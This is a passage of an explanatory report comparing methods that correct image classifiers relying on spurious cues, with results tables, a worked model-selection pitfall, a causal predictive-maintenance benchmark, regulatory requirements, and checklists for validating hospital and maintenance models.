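All except CFKD received the correct cue labels. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group-DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
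| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
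| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine versions, though its lead over DFR on the follicle data could be due to one or two test images. It did worse on Camelyon17, the dataset most like a problem a hospital would face. On the asymmetric version, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the edited tissue images were realistic.

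### How counterfactual knowledge distillation works

Bender and other researchers introduced the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). An editor changes each training image until the model's prediction flips, and an expert then judges whether the edit changed the true class. If it did not, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. Delzer and Bender discarded the edited images whose true class had changed and retrained the model's final layer on the enlarged dataset.

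Suppose a model detects cancer using only the hospital's colour cast. Its training data contain 392 healthy and 8 cancerous images from hospital A, and 8 healthy and 392 cancerous images from hospital B. The editor can flip the prediction for a healthy image from A just by giving it B's colours. A pathologist would still see healthy tissue, so the edited image counts as a healthy image with B's colours. Adding such edited copies of all 784 images in the two large groups to the training data would increase each small group from 8 images to 400, and colour would no longer predict cancer.

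CFKD probably did better mostly because it could create hundreds of images of each rare combination, while the other methods had to learn from eight. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that CFKD can work even when it starts with no counterexamples. When they replaced the expert's judgements with random ones, the corrected model did no better than chance, so the benefit came from the expert's knowledge and not simply from having more images.

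CFKD's results also depend on the editor. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD reached 78.7% with the SCE editor. With FastDiME, which is designed for small objects, it reached only 50.8%, which is worse than the uncorrected model.

The comparison probably makes CFKD look better than it is. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation. A hospital with such data could train its diagnostic model on them directly. The 2025 paper used a human expert, but only on Squares, where anyone can see the right answer. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, and five of CFKD's nine scores are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the newer study is not an independent replication.

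### Choosing a model with two counterexamples

Correction methods have settings, and developers usually try many and keep the model with the best validation score. With only two validation images for a rare combination, accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a poor model classifies 30% of such images correctly. It has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 equally poor models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is

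1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85

The developer could easily choose that model and believe that the shortcut was gone.

Delzer and Bender ran into this problem when they used SpRAy to get cue labels. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions, usually after a lot of manual work. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare combination belonged there. With these labels, the RR-ClArC model that did best in validation scored 57.0% on the test images. Another of the 20 leading candidates would have scored close to the 68.7% that RR-ClArC achieved with correct labels, but Delzer and Bender could not have identified it from the validation images.

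SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a property the researchers had not planted, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour behind a face. These could have been other shortcuts, but nobody tested whether they were.

CFKD chooses a model by feedback accuracy rather than validation accuracy. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals in which the expert agrees that the true class changed. If an expert accepts 60 of 200 counterfactuals, the feedback accuracy is 30%, which strongly suggests that the model relies on features other than those that define the class. A developer could use this measure as a check even without correcting the model. A high value is weaker evidence that the model uses no shortcut, because the smallest change that flips a prediction can leave out a shortcut the model uses.

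### Using a causal predictor instead

A developer could also build a model that uses only known causes of failure. In *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with ordinary prediction models on a dataset of 10,000 computer-controlled machine tools, about 3.3% of which fail. They assumed that a missed failure costs $25,000, a failure caught in time $5,000 and a false alarm $500.

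The causal model has a separate equation for each of four types of failure. The probability of overstrain, for example, depends on tool wear multiplied by torque and on the type of machine. The model then combines the four probabilities:

*P*(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*_wear)(1 − *p*_heat)(1 − *p*_power)(1 − *p*_strain)

Compared with waiting for machines to break down, the causal model reduced costs by 66.4% and a random forest reduced them by 70.8%. A perfect model could have saved at most 80%, because each failure caught in time still costs $5,000. On average, the random forest missed about 2 of the 66 failures in the test set, and the causal model missed about 6.

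The causal model can also indicate the type of failure. In one test, it correctly identified all 62 failures due to heat, power or overstrain, but only one of seven due to tool wear. The result is less impressive because the data are simulated using documented rules for each type of failure, and the researchers built the same mechanisms into their model by hand.

The benchmark is a weak test for spurious correlations because its training and test data come from the same simulation, so any spurious cue would have helped in both. A better test would add a sensor whose readings accompany failures in the training data but not in the test data. The random forest could learn to use that sensor, but the causal model would not. All five authors work for Causify AI, which develops causal AI, although the random forest ranked first in their results.

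### What regulators ask for

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data, and developers should check for patients and sites shared between the two. The data should also represent the intended patients. Developers should test models under realistic clinical conditions and give users clear information.

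The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must examine their data for bias, show that the system is accurate and robust, and explain its performance and limits well enough for users to interpret its output. These requirements generally apply to a maintenance model only if it is a safety component, for example in the electricity supply.

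Neither the FDA principles nor the Act calls for counterfactual explanations. A developer could submit counterfactual tests as evidence of robustness, but would still need results from representative data.

### Checking a hospital model

If a hospital wants to use a model to detect collapsed lungs in its emergency department, the developer and the doctors should agree on the limits before they see any results.

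1. Describe the patients and list the suspected cues. These patients have not been treated, so the model must work without chest drains. Other possible cues include text on the image and the scanner's contrast.
2. Test the model on recent patients from that department, including at least 100 with an untreated collapsed lung. Suppose the doctors require it to detect 85% of them. If it detects 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 94%, so the hospital should wait for more cases. Stop if the whole interval is below 85%.
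3. Compare error rates with and without each suspected cue, using older records if necessary. Stop if the model misses far more collapsed lungs when there is no drain.
4. Look for other cues by clustering attribution maps and running open-ended counterfactual searches. Ask a radiologist to review the results, and add any doubtful cue to the list.
5. Add and remove each listed cue in real X-rays, and make control edits for comparison. Stop if changing a cue alters more diagnoses than the agreed limit. This applies to the scanner's contrast even if the model did well in step 2, because the hospital may replace the scanner.
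6. If the developer retrains the model, repeat the tests with new patients and a different editor. Retraining on edited images can create a new spurious correlation, as it did with RoentMod.

Without data from the emergency department, steps 3 to 5 can give the hospital reasons to reject the model, but they can't show that it is accurate enough to use.

### Checking a maintenance model

Suppose a plant wants a model to detect bearing faults in its motors from vibration.

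1. Test the model on whole machines that were not in the training data, which is stricter than bearing-wise splitting. Include the speeds and loads at which the plant operates. With the costs in Dhande and colleagues' benchmark, catching one failure saves $20,000, enough to pay for 40 false alarms. Stop if the model would cost more than the plant's present maintenance method.
2. Filter recordings of faulty bearings to match the average spectrum of other bearings with the same fault. Stop if this hides more faults than the agreed limit, since the model probably relies on the sound of particular bearings or machines.
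3. Generate counterfactuals at several speeds and check whether they alter the expected fault frequency for each speed. If they keep altering one fixed frequency instead, filter it out of real recordings while preserving the rhythm of the impacts. Stop if the model then misses faults it had detected.
4. Run the model alongside the existing inspections until it has encountered enough real faults to measure its detection rate. Stop if it misses faults that the inspections find more often than the agreed limit allows. If faults are too rare to measure this, keep the inspections and use the model only for additional warnings.
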